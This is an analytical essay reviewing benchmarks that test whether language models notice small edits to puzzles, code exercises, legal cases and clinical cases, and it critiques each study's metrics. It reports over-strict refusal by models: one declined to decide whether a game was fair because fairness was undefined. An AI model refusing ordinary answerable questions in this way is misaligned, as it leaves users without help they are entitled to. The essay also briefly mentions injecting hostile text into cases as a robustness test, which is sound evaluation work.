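The instruction raised scores on altered problems by about 5 points on average, so some of the drop probably occurred because models took the alterations for mistakes. If that explained the whole drop, and the models believed the guarantee, scores should have returned almost to their original level. But models may not believe such a guarantee, so suspected mistakes could account for more than 5 points of the drop.

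The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems by 37 points. A tester who looked only at the altered problems would have counted the instruction as a clear improvement for Gemini. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording. For example, they refused to decide whether a game was fair because the problem hadn't defined fairness.

Showing a model five other altered problems with their solutions also raised scores, by about 10 points on average across nine representative models. This suggests that some errors occurred because the models didn't expect a trap. Even with the examples, they scored far lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

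Of the altered text problems, 32 have no solution, and no model scored above 15% on these. Golsefid similarly found that models rarely flagged impossible premises. But the unsolvable problems don't account for most of the drop, since leaving them out raises o1's score on altered problems only from about 30% to 34%.

Results on the image problems, many of them based on famous optical illusions, were similar to what Vo and colleagues found with altered pictures of familiar objects. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 91.2% on the original problems to 17.9% on the altered ones. It rose to 40.7% when the model was told to take the question literally, so the 17.9% score understated how many altered problems it could answer.

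*Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, on RoR-Bench's altered text problems. The models averaged 28.2%, with OpenAI's o3 at 25.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.0%, so these two newer models did little better than o1.

They then placed answers and reasoning in the prompt. Five models that reveal their reasoning averaged about 29% with nothing added, but only 8.1% when the prompt included the original problem's answer and reasoning. They averaged 41.4% with the original answer and the correct new reasoning, and 56.6% with the correct new answer and the original reasoning.

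Wu and colleagues conclude that models depend mainly on remembered answers. Their experiment is better evidence of how models use an answer in the prompt than of how they recall one from training. They also supplied the correct answer and falsely warned that it was wrong. Accuracy fell, as it should if models follow the warning, but the models didn't ignore the answer. DeepSeek-R1 still scored 51.3%, more than double its score with no answer supplied.

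A model's written reasoning can show whether it noticed the edit. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), which altered competition problems and famous puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, reports that models sometimes understand the new condition and then override it with the familiar solution. In those cases the model didn't misread the problem, but it may have thought the new condition was a mistake, and we can tell only if its reasoning also shows why it dropped the condition.

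### Programs marked against the old question

Programming exercises seem well suited to this kind of test because a computer can run the answers. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 exercises from the website LeetCode and collected 11,853 responses from six models. They edited each exercise in up to ten cumulative steps, either deleting text, replacing ordinary words with obscure technical terms, or swapping a pivotal word, such as "max" for "min". In half the versions, they also replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one.

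They ran every program against the *original* exercise's tests. The table shows how often the programs passed.

| Edit | Function name kept | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Obscure terms added | 56% | 46% |
| Pivotal word swapped | 46% | 34% |

When the names were kept, 54% of programs failed the old tests after a word swap. Ismailov and Asanova count these programs as having reacted to the edit. But if the swap changes "maximum" to "minimum", a correct program fails the old tests, and so does one with a bug. Finding out how many of the 54% were correct would require new tests for the edited exercise.

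Some of those failures had nothing to do with the edits, because the models failed 8–15% of the exercises before any edit. Subtracting that baseline leaves roughly 39 to 46 percentage points for the word swaps, and that remainder still includes new bugs. Because the swaps are cumulative, a later one can partly reverse an earlier one. The figures also pool all the steps, so they don't measure the effect of a single changed word.

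A pass is also ambiguous. One exercise asks for the number of segments in a string, defined as unbroken runs of "non-space characters". An edit changed "characters" to "phonemes" (speech sounds), and all six models still split the text at the spaces. The paper treats this as a failure to adapt, but splitting at the spaces is a sensible reading of the new wording and may well give the same count.

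The paper reports an 85% pass rate even after 90% of the prompt is deleted, but its stated method removes 10% of the *remaining* text at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps. Also, a function name like "maxProfit" nearly gives away the exercise, and if it stays after "max" becomes "min" in the description, the prompt contradicts itself. A model that keeps the old solution may be following the name instead of the description.

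To save money, Ismailov and Asanova ran the three reasoning models only on versions with hidden names, so the 85% and 54% come from the other three models. Where they could compare the two groups, the reasoning models passed the old tests 4 points more often when the edits used obscure terms, and showed no clear difference when the edits swapped words. For every kind of edit, models passed the old tests less often when the name was hidden. This suggests that models use the name to identify the exercise, but not that they solve the edited version correctly without it.

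### Predicting the wrong answer in advance

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026) reduces the ambiguity by calculating the expected wrong answers before testing any models. The study changed one condition in a scientific problem so that the usual method no longer applied, then worked out the exact numbers that method would give. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned those numbers.

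Difficulty alone would be an unlikely explanation, because models that struggle with a problem tend to make different errors. A prediction like this also catches a remembered method that produces a new number, which a search for the old answer would miss. It can't distinguish recall from the correction of a suspected error in the problem, since a model that silently restores the original condition would return the same numbers. A tester could distinguish the two by combining the prediction with RoR-Bench's guarantee that the problem is correct.

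Enabling reasoning narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered problems for every model in the study, but didn't close it. The models did worst on problems that the edit moved into a different physical regime, where a different formula applies, solving 42% of them.

Results for the newest models are still scarce. The 2026 scores on the same altered riddles range from 35% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with extended reasoning off. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6.1, which solved 74.8% of 255 human-written puzzles. The paper checks for recall with puzzles posted after the model's training data ended. But none of the puzzles has an altered version, so a high score doesn't show that a model would answer correctly if a condition in a familiar puzzle were changed.

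## Legal and financial cases in which one fact decides the outcome

A written rule can serve as the oracle, as a solver did for the logic puzzles. Once someone has stated the rule precisely, a program can compute the correct answer before and after an edit. Small edits often have large effects under such rules, because the rules sort facts that vary by degrees into a few outcomes.

Under Chinese drug law, as Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) encode it in *Which Changes Matter?*, selling less than 10 grams of methamphetamine with no aggravating circumstances carries at most three years in prison, while selling 10 to 50 grams carries at least seven. An increase from 9 grams to 10 therefore changes the sentencing range, although a larger increase from 2 grams to 9 does not.

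Thresholds are only one source of jumps. Suppose a university has three rules for hotel bills:

1. It pays bills of up to 500 yuan a night.
2. It also pays a higher bill if the head of department approved it in advance.
3. It never pays without an invoice, whatever the other rules allow.

Rule 1 sets a threshold, rule 2 makes an exception to it, and rule 3 takes priority over both. Together they amount to

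paid = invoice AND (price ≤ 500 OR approved)

The table applies three edits to each of four claims. Bold marks a changed answer.

| Claim | Original answer | Price goes up by 40 yuan | Approval added or removed | Invoice added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 yuan, invoice, no approval | Paid | **Refused** | Paid | **Refused** |
| 520 yuan, invoice, no approval | Refused | Refused | **Paid** | Refused |
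| 520 yuan, invoice, approval | Paid | Paid | **Refused** | **Refused** |
| 480 yuan, no invoice, no approval | Refused | Refused | Refused | **Paid** |

For the first claim, raising the price is a decisive edit and adding an approval is a control edit. For the second claim, the reverse is true. Neither edit changes the outcome of the last claim, because the missing invoice already determines it. A tester therefore has to apply the rules to each edited case.

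### Edits with proved answers

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with formal proofs. Many of its 1,379 cases depend on how rules interact, such as which of two rules overrides the other. The 1,079 finance cases apply a reimbursement policy from Fudan University. The 300 law cases use ten sets of rules, five loosely based on Chinese criminal law and five invented so that models can't rely on remembered law.

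GPT-5.3 drafted the formal version of the reimbursement policy, and people checked and corrected it. Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a conclusion only if every step follows from the stated rules, then verified the answer to each case. Sixteen model configurations averaged 53.9% on the whole benchmark, and the best, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 66.0%. The average was 81% on the law cases, which implies about 46% on the finance cases. Many of the finance cases combine several claims or categories of staff.

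For the test of edits, Wu and colleagues took 250 cases and made two new versions of each, keeping the rules the same. The decisive edit changed a single fact so that the correct answer changed, while the control edit changed a single fact but left the answer the same. Formal checks confirmed that all 500 edits had the intended effect. Where possible, both edits changed the same type of value, such as a yes-or-no fact.

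They gave the three versions separately to two models, one of them in two modes.

| | MiniMax-M3, thinking on | MiniMax-M3, thinking off | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 58.4% | 56.4% | 54.8% |
| Right after the decisive edit | 62.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Right after the decisive edit, if right on the original | 87.0% | 75.9% | 86.9% |
| Answer changed after the control edit, or was missing | 23.6% | 34.0% | 22.8% |
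| Right on all three versions | 47.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The third row shows how well the models updated answers that had been correct. They failed in 13.0% to 24.1% of those cases. These failures may include both over-invariance and changes to a wrong new answer, which the measure doesn't separate.

The fourth row includes cases in which the original answer was wrong, so it doesn't measure only the damage from harmless edits. A model that went from a wrong answer to the right one would count as a failure. The published percentages imply that MiniMax-M3, with thinking on, failed the control test in 59 of the 250 cases. It got both the original and the decisive edit right in 127 cases, and got the control edit wrong in 8 of those. In another 19 cases, it got the original right but the decisive edit wrong. So at most 27 of the 59 failures replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and at least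 32 came from cases it had already got wrong.

Chance may also account for some of the changes. MiniMax-M3 ran at a setting that makes its answers partly random, and Wu and colleagues didn't rerun the unedited cases to see how often the answer changed without an edit. GLM-5.3-Flash ran at a setting that removes most of this randomness and still failed 22.8% of control tests.

A model that ignores every edit scores zero in the last row, as it does on contrast consistency. A model that changes its answer every time also scores zero, because the last row includes a control edit. Thinking improved MiniMax-M3's score in this row by almost 10 points, but its accuracy on the original cases by only 2, so most of the benefit would have been missed if only ordinary accuracy had been measured.

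Priorities and exceptions caused many of the errors in the law cases. GPT-6 Astra reviewed a sample of 64 answers, most chosen because they were wrong, and confirmed a reasoning error in 15. In 14 of those, the answering model had misapplied a priority or an exception.

### Sorting the edits that matter in law

Chen and colleagues list types of edits that should change a criminal judgment and types that shouldn't. The table groups some of them by subject.

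| Subject of the edit | Should not change the judgment | Should change it |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant | Gender, ethnicity, wealth | Role in the offence, or a status that the offence requires |
| Past conduct | Unrelated earlier behaviour | A record that makes the defendant a repeat offender |
| What happened | Paraphrase, reordering, irrelevant background | The amount, the harm, or who caused it |
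| State of mind | Emotional language about the crime | Intention instead of negligence |
| The law | A similar statute that doesn't apply | Facts that turn theft into fraud |

Individual fairness needs a measure of how similar two people are. This list doesn't need one because it names the differences that count. But a category like "the defendant" isn't enough to tell whether an edit matters. For example, a defendant's job is irrelevant to most thefts but decisive for an offence that only public officials can commit.

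Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases, each pair containing an original and an edited version labelled with the statutes that apply. Their edits are looser than those in HOLogicBench. The example record adds an intermediary, a benefit and a voluntary surrender to a bribery case all at once, so if a model gets the new case wrong, nobody can tell which fact it mishandled. The published breakdown by type of edit adds up to only 296 cases, so the main results may rest on far fewer than 8,000.

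The paper's main text defines *change alignment*, its measure for edits that should change the answer, as

Align(f) = the share of edited cases τ(x) for which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

where f is the model, x is the original case and τ is the edit. The formula has no term for the new correct answer, so it rewards any change of output. If an edit turns theft into robbery and the model switches from theft to fraud, it gets full credit. A program that picked statutes at random would score close to 100%.

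The appendix defines change alignment more strictly, as the average score against the new correct statutes. It also defines *statute correctness*, which requires the model to name exactly the right set of statutes. The table gives these scores for GPT-5.2 with three kinds of prompt and for LexGuard, a system Chen and colleagues built around the same model. In the last column, the edit added hostile text that should have changed nothing.

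| | Overall | Change alignment | Statute correctness | Same statutes after hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 72.4% | 74.3% | 69.1% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with legal reasoning steps | 73.4% | 75.0% | 70.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, with worked examples | 73.6% | 73.6% | 73.6% | 7.4% |
| LexGuard | 81.0% | 83.5% | 77.0% | 26.0% |

The scores don't quite fit the stricter definitions either. An exact match should earn the full score, so the share of exact matches can't be higher than the average score on the same cases. But with worked examples, the share of exact matches is 73.61% and the average score is 73.59%. In every row, the overall score is also very close to 62% of the second column plus 38% of the third. That would make sense if "statute correctness" were the score on answer-preserving edits, though the paper doesn't say so. LexGuard leads in both columns whichever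 definition is right, but it is unclear what its 83.5% measures.

The last column shows why the printed formula is risky. The hostile text included invented legal authorities and demands for a particular verdict. When GPT-5.2 was asked directly, this text led it to change its list of statutes in about 94% of cases, although the correct list was the same. A model this unstable could score well on the printed formula without identifying which fact had changed. Hostile text is a harsher test than a paraphrase, so the 94% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording would change the list.

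### What a solver can and can't check

LexGuard splits the work between language models and a solver. One model reads the case as a prosecutor and another as a defence lawyer. Each lists facts and proposes statutes. A solver called Z3 then checks which statutes have all their conditions met, using rules of the form

article applies AND clause applies ⇒ range of permitted sentences

Facts such as the defendant's ethnicity don't appear in any condition, so they can't influence this last step. They could still influence the models that extract the facts.

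The system is weakest at that earlier step, as the paper's own walkthrough shows. In the case description, police arrested a man who had sold 2 grams of methamphetamine, and he confessed. The description mentions earlier administrative detentions and compulsory drug treatment, but no earlier prison sentence. The two models turned the arrest into a voluntary surrender and the detentions into previous convictions. Z3's logic was sound, but because it relied on these nonexistent convictions, it wrongly confirmed that the article on repeat offenders applied, with a heavier punishment.

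Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can spread through the system, but the solver still seems to help on average. On a collection of real Chinese cases, removing it lowered the F1 score for finding the specific offence from 79.0% to 61.0%. This score reflects both missed and wrongly added statutes.

### Changing the rule and keeping the facts

A tester can also keep the facts the same and change the rule. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this with seven open-weight models in *Cited but Not Consulted*. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. A model is asked first whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which bans torture and inhuman treatment. The right answer is probably yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

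In other cases, the facts violate both articles or neither, so the correct verdict is the same for both articles. A low rate of changed verdicts in a mixed sample therefore does not prove over-invariance. Sadhu and colleagues addressed this by drawing another sample in which the two correct verdicts differ, so a model that was always right would change its verdict every time.

On the human rights cases in that sample, five models changed their verdicts 21% to 53% of the time. On US Supreme Court opinions, where they had to decide which of two areas of law a case mainly concerned, they changed them 33% to 67% of the time. On confidentiality agreements, six models changed their verdicts 50% to 67% of the time, but each had only 10 to 12 usable cases. The other two samples had about 30 cases per model, so comparisons between individual models are unreliable. There is much clearer evidence that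 the models share a tendency to repeat verdicts that should have changed.

As a control, Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about the same article, which changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the mixed sample of human rights cases. Llama-3-8B changed 15% of its verdicts after a harmless rewording and 21% when the correct verdict had changed, so it barely distinguished between the two.

Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" in extracts from US court decisions and asked the models to choose the matching legal holding. The answer changed in at most 22% of cases. This edit is closer to a control than to a decisive edit because, as they point out, the rest of the extract may well determine the holding without the name, so keeping the same answer could be correct.

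The audit's main finding is that a correct citation is weak evidence that a model applied the authority it cited. The prompt told models to name the authority they relied on, and they named the right one in 67% to 100% of their answers. But their verdicts often stayed the same when a different authority required a different result.

### Guilty and innocent versions of the same case

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of paired legal cases here, with 11,478 pairs covering 261 Chinese criminal charges. In each pair, the first version of the case supports the charge, and the second changes one decisive condition. That condition may be an element of the offence, a justification such as self-defence, or a reason the defendant isn't responsible, such as being too young.

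These edits are harder to write than a price change. If a defendant is accused of stealing three times, an innocent explanation for one theft does not defeat the charge, so the new fact has to explain all three. A claim of self-defence works only if the attack was still going on when the defendant acted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the edited versions under these constraints, without phrases like "not guilty" that would reveal the answer.

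Two criminal-law students then independently reviewed each of 12,564 candidate pairs. They agreed on whether to keep a pair 88% of the time, and a law professor decided the other 1,492. The 12% disagreement suggests that experts can't always tell at a glance whether one new fact defeats a charge, though some of it may have been about the writing, which the reviewers also checked.

Wang and colleagues use the pairs to study *guilty bias*, a model's tendency to keep a guilty verdict when the grounds for it are gone. Making the model less likely to convict would reduce this error, but could also lead it to acquit defendants whose charges the facts support. Their method, PROSE, slightly changes the model's weights to push unsupported verdicts towards "not established", while penalising changes to verdicts that were already right.

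The researchers compared PROSE with raising the score a model needs for a guilty verdict by enough to correct the same share of false guilty verdicts. Raising the required score reversed 17.5% of Qwen3-8B's correct guilty verdicts, while PROSE reversed 8.5%. For GLM-4-9B, the figures were 24.3% and 7.1%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on both halves of the pairs did even better, with Qwen3-8B scoring 98.9% on new pairs made in the same way. Wang and colleagues also tested the model on 200 cases from another collection, each in four versions. One had all the facts, one had fewer facts but enough to support the charge, one lacked a decisive fact, and one contained only the accusation. Without the second version, a model could pass by treating every short text as insufficient.

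| Qwen3-8B on the 200 cases | Accepted the charge without enough support | Rejected the charge despite enough support |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on pairs | 63.0% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs | 96.5% | 1.5% |
| PROSE | 49.5% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning made the model accept almost every charge, including bare accusations. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned clues specific to how the pairs were written. One obvious candidate is the mention of a forensic psychiatric evaluation, which the instructions required in cases of mental incapacity, so a model could learn to acquit whenever it saw those words. The new test also measures something different, since the pairs add a fact that defeats the charge, while these cases leave out a fact that supports it. PROSE did better, but still accepted the charge in about half of the cases that lacked support.

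### What the formal rule leaves out

A proof of the correct answer is reliable only if the law and the facts were translated accurately into formal terms. For HOLogicBench, Wu and colleagues simplified the criminal provisions and added or removed conditions to suit the task, so a proof about their version is weak evidence of what a Chinese court would decide. The prose that a model reads can also differ from the formal case. GPT-6 Astra compared 52 pairs of answers, mostly chosen because thinking had changed whether the model was marked right. It attributed 14 of the differences to an unclear problem or faulty scoring.

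Courts also have to establish the facts. In a formal case, the stolen phone's value of 2,900 yuan is given, but in a real case the defence may dispute the valuation, and a witness may be lying. Wang and colleagues therefore label only whether the supplied facts support the charge, which is a narrower question than whether the defendant is guilty.

Some rules have no exact limit to test. Suppose the university paid "reasonable" hotel costs instead of bills up to 500 yuan. Raising a bill from 480 to 4,800 yuan would almost certainly change the answer, but raising it to 520 might not, and two careful administrators could set different limits. Legal philosophers call such terms *open-textured*. Chen and colleagues leave them for future work because their system assumes that each rule has one fixed reading. A programmer could define "reasonable" as "up to 500 yuan", and a solver would then prove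 that 520 changes the answer, but that limit would come from the programmer's definition rather than the university's rule.

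## Clinical cases edited so that the diagnosis or treatment changes

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) points out that doctors in training learn to ask how a diagnosis would change if a key finding were absent or different. Testers can put the same question to a model by editing a clinical case. But much of medicine has no written rule that determines the right answer, so it often takes clinical knowledge to tell which findings are decisive.

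In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical advice written by AI models, and had to distinguish edits that matter from those that don't. In one example, a man has a blood potassium of 6.1 mmol/L, which is dangerously high. The advice sets a long-term blood pressure target of below 130/80 and calls for same-day emergency assessment if his potassium reaches 6.5. Relaxing the blood pressure target to 135/85 would not change what a clinician does, because guidelines vary by about that much. Lowering the potassium limit to 6.0 would send him to hospital today, because his potassium is already above it.

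These edits change the advice, but a change in the facts of a case can also cross a threshold, as in the sentencing rules. If the limit is 6.5, a patient whose potassium rises from 6.1 to 6.6 needs emergency assessment.

The same edit can also matter for one patient and not for another. For a patient whose only problem is a blood pressure of 132/82, moving the target from 130/80 to 135/85 could decide whether a doctor adds a drug. Farrow and colleagues are not quite consistent about this edit. They reject it as clinically insignificant in their instructions to a judge model, but use it as an example of a wrong threshold in their table of clinically relevant errors.

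One edit to advice about a child's ear infection replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with "aspirin". Both clinicians who reviewed the edit said it could change the child's treatment, and the one who gave a full explanation cited Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness linked to aspirin in children.

### Replacing the finding that points to the diagnosis

The largest test of this kind is by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*. It has 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the habit of sticking with a familiar solution that the water-jug experiments demonstrated. The cases come from DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated patients, and language models edited them in four steps:

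1. Select cases in which DDXPlus gives the correct diagnosis and its closest competitor almost the same probability, less than 0.5 percentage points apart.
2. Turn the patient's data into a first-person account.
3. Find the single phrase that most clearly supports the original diagnosis over the competitor. Replace it with a finding of similar weight from the DDXPlus knowledge base's entry for the competitor, rewriting only that sentence.
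4. Show the result to three judge models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and keep the pair if at least two accept the new diagnosis.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast pulse and low blood oxygen. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the correct diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the edited version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The correct diagnosis changes to pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. Both versions mention relatives who have had a collapsed lung, which makes the original diagnosis tempting in the edited version.

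The main measure is the *Bias Trap Rate*:

Bias Trap Rate = (pairs in which the model gives the original diagnosis to both versions) / (pairs in which it diagnoses the original correctly)

This measure of over-invariance leaves out both the cases the model couldn't diagnose in the first place and the model's switches to a wrong new diagnosis. The table adds these, calculated from the published accuracies. The last three columns cover only the pairs in which the model got the original right.

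| Model | Right on the original | Gave the correct new diagnosis | Kept the old diagnosis (Bias Trap Rate) | Gave another wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 29.1% | 51.9% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 20.5% | 60.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 29.4% | 43.0% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 26.8% | 46.1% | 27.1% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | 40.9% | 28.5% | 53.9% | 17.6% |
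| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 45.0% | 15.9% | 66.1% | 18.0% |
| Lingshu-7B, a small medical model | 14.9% | 21.4% | 36.7% | 41.8% |

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to this error because they have stronger priors about what usually occurs together. The extra columns weaken that argument. GPT-5 has a higher Bias Trap Rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the two gave the new diagnosis equally often and differed mainly in which wrong answers they gave. Lingshu-7B has the lowest rate in the table only because it often switched to a third disease. Chen and colleagues themselves find no clear relationship between accuracy and the Bias Trap Rate across all the models.

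In over a third of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the new finding. In the rest, the reasoning mentioned the finding but gave it too little weight or explained it away. GPT-5 sorted its own errors into these categories, though people checked a subset.

Chen and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3-32B that lists the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis. It raised accuracy on the originals from 40.3% to 69.5% and cut the Bias Trap Rate from 43.5% to 33.8%. Unlike the other models, the system had learned from 853 practice cases drawn from DDXPlus, so the evidence lists may not account for all of the improvement. The system still got both versions right in only 24.2% of pairs.

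### Are the new diagnoses correct?

Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs, answering yes or no to seven questions, such as whether the diagnoses were appropriate and whether the edit was minimal. They judged 96.1% of the pairs valid. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The review is reassuring, but its numbers aren't quite consistent. A pair had to pass all seven questions to count as valid, so the share of valid pairs can't be higher than 94.3%, the pass rate on the hardest question. The reported share is higher, so either the rule was looser than the paper describes or the two figures were calculated differently.

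The judge models checked whether the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, but not whether the old one was now wrong, which the test also requires. In the chest pain case, a past clot makes pulmonary embolism much more likely, but it doesn't rule out a collapsed lung in a young smoker with a family history of one. Some of the answers that count as falling into the trap may therefore be defensible. This is a particular risk in MedEinst because the two diagnoses were almost tied before the edit.

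The edits change only a few words, but replacing the most telling finding in a case with one that points to another disease changes the evidence much more than raising a potassium reading by 0.5 does. A failure is therefore more worrying, because the model missed a strong clue, but a model that passes might still miss a subtler one. The test also has no control edits to check whether a model changes its answer when it shouldn't.

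The simulated patients are a more serious limitation. The published example is a list of symptoms in which the man describes his pain as "heartbreaking" and rates it 6 out of 10. It includes no scan result that would settle the diagnosis, whereas a real doctor would order imaging for either version of this patient. The edit may therefore change which diagnosis best fits the list without changing the sensible next step. This makes MedEinst better evidence about whether models use a decisive clue than about how often they would mistreat patients.

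*MamaBench* (2026) uses cases written by experts instead of simulated patients. It covers 371 conditions in maternal and child health, and its narratives are closer to how a parent might talk, with lines such as "He is 10 days old and refusing to eat". The experts changed as few details as they could to shift the diagnosis. They replaced a symptom or made one more severe, altered a risk factor, changed the timing or added a second illness. The benchmark defines "diagnostic fixation" as the same error that the Bias Trap Rate measures.

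### Asking the model to find the edit

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) had models edit the cases themselves. They gave six models 150 questions from MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. After a model answered a question, the researchers picked a different answer option and told the model to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the edited question. They counted an attempt as valid if the model's answer changed to the chosen option and an automated judge found the edit plausible and limited.

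| Model | Accuracy on the questions | Valid edits |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |

Only 228 of the 900 attempted edits were valid. In 57% of the failures, the edit was reasonable but did not change the correct answer. For example, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with an inflamed bowel from a man to a woman, which does not affect what the biopsy should show. Another 26% changed too much of the case, and most of the rest restated the target answer without changing any clinical facts.

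The low scores don't all reflect poor medical reasoning. The target was the first option that differed from the model's answer, so some targets may be impossible to reach with a small edit. If the options describe biopsy findings in unrelated diseases, making a different option correct may mean rewriting most of the case.

A valid edit isn't necessarily correct. No clinician checked the results, and a model could succeed by making an irrelevant change and then wrongly switching to the target answer. GPT-4o mini, one of the models under test, judged 837 of the 900 attempts. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues fairly describe the measure as a test of local consistency.

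### Jumps that come from the answer format

One of the valid edits shows how a list of options can create a jump. A man weighing 50 kg needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting. The question gives a volume of distribution of 60 mL per kg and a target concentration of 0.5 units per mL, so

dose = 60 × weight × 0.5 = 30 units per kg of body weight

At the patient's original weight of 50 kg, the correct dose is 1,500 units, which is option B. MedGemma changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose to 3,000 units and makes option A correct.

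The required dose rises steadily with weight, by 30 units per kilogram, so its Lipschitz constant is 30. But the only options between 1,000 and 5,000 units are 1,500 (B) and 3,000 (A). If a model picks the nearest option, its answer switches from B to A at 75 kg. A man of 74 kg needs 2,220 units and a man of 76 kg needs 2,280, a difference of under 3%, yet the chosen doses differ by a factor of two. Neither option is right for either man. A tester who asked for the dose as a number could check whether the model's answer rises by the right amount.

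When a model must give a single diagnosis and two diseases are almost equally likely, a slight shift in the evidence can change its answer, although a doctor would keep both diseases in mind. Asking the model for the probability of each disease would show how small the shift is.

Other abrupt changes in output remain whatever the answer format. The danger from high potassium rises gradually, but the patient either goes to hospital today or doesn't, so the advice has to set a threshold. A model that follows the advice should change its recommendation abruptly at 6.5 mmol/L, even if it can answer in its own words.

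### Details that shouldn't count

In *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) measured gradual changes in a model's preferences, not only its final choice. They split each case into separate findings, showed five small open-weight models different combinations, and recorded the *margin*, the score of one diagnosis minus that of its strongest rival. Each score is the log probability the model assigns to that diagnosis's answer letter.

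They then looked for findings with a joint effect. For two findings a and b, the *interaction* is

margin(a and b) − margin(a) − margin(b) + margin(neither)

Suppose the margin for asthma is −2 with neither wheezing nor a history of asthma, −1 with either finding alone, and 3 with both. Each finding alone adds 1, so if their effects were additive, the margin with both would be 0. The actual margin is 3, so the interaction is 3, which testing one finding at a time would miss.

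Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus cases. They accepted 111 as clinically sensible, questioned 8 and rejected 11. In the rejected ones, the absence of recent travel increased support for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder), and details about the skin supported diagnoses such as an inguinal hernia or influenza. The sample deliberately included suspicious cases, so 11 in 130 isn't an estimate of how often models make this error.

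An irrelevant detail can shift a model's preference without changing its diagnosis. When Liao and colleagues removed the skin details from a hernia case, the margin for hernia rose by 2.25 and the diagnosis stayed the same. Removing them raised the margin by 3.75 in an influenza case but lowered it by 7.50 in a case of lupus, a disease that often affects the skin. Whether this deletion is a control edit or a potentially decisive one therefore depends on the diagnosis.

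Models can also give relevant evidence too much weight. A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, is relevant to diagnosing it. Removing that history lowered one model's margin for the disease by 9.50 without changing its answer. It lowered another model's margin by 6.13 and changed that model's diagnosis.

Removing a finding also doesn't reverse it. If a tester deletes "no chest pain" from a case, there is no longer any record of whether the patient has chest pain. To test the opposite finding, the tester has to write that the patient has chest pain.

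Deb Purkayastha and colleagues tried a different control, adding a short description of the patient's race and sex. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. This is weak evidence of bias, because the added text always gave an age of 45 unless an age was detected at the start of the question. One edited case described a 45-year-old white male and a 25-year-old woman in the same sentence. The models also ran at a setting that makes answers partly random. The overall figure should equal the average of the six models' published rates, since each model made the same number of comparisons, but that average is 36%.

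*The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, a small study from 2025, tested the effects of irrelevant details and relevant context. Irrelevant details changed the diagnosis in 3 of 10 cases for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini, while relevant context changed it in 77.8% of cases for ChatGPT and 55.6% for Gemini. Both models changed their diagnoses more often in response to relevant context, but these rates include changes to a wrong diagnosis.

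### How clinicians react to the same edits

A model's reaction to an edited case is easier to interpret alongside a clinician's. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians' and models' answers to the same questions about cases with altered gender markers, writing style or format. The questions covered whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed tests or a referral. The clinicians did not see the models' answers.

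*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same three questions but restricts some comparisons to cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. These comparisons measure each model's accuracy on those cases before and after the edit. Without the restriction, a model could be penalized for a change that most physicians would also make.

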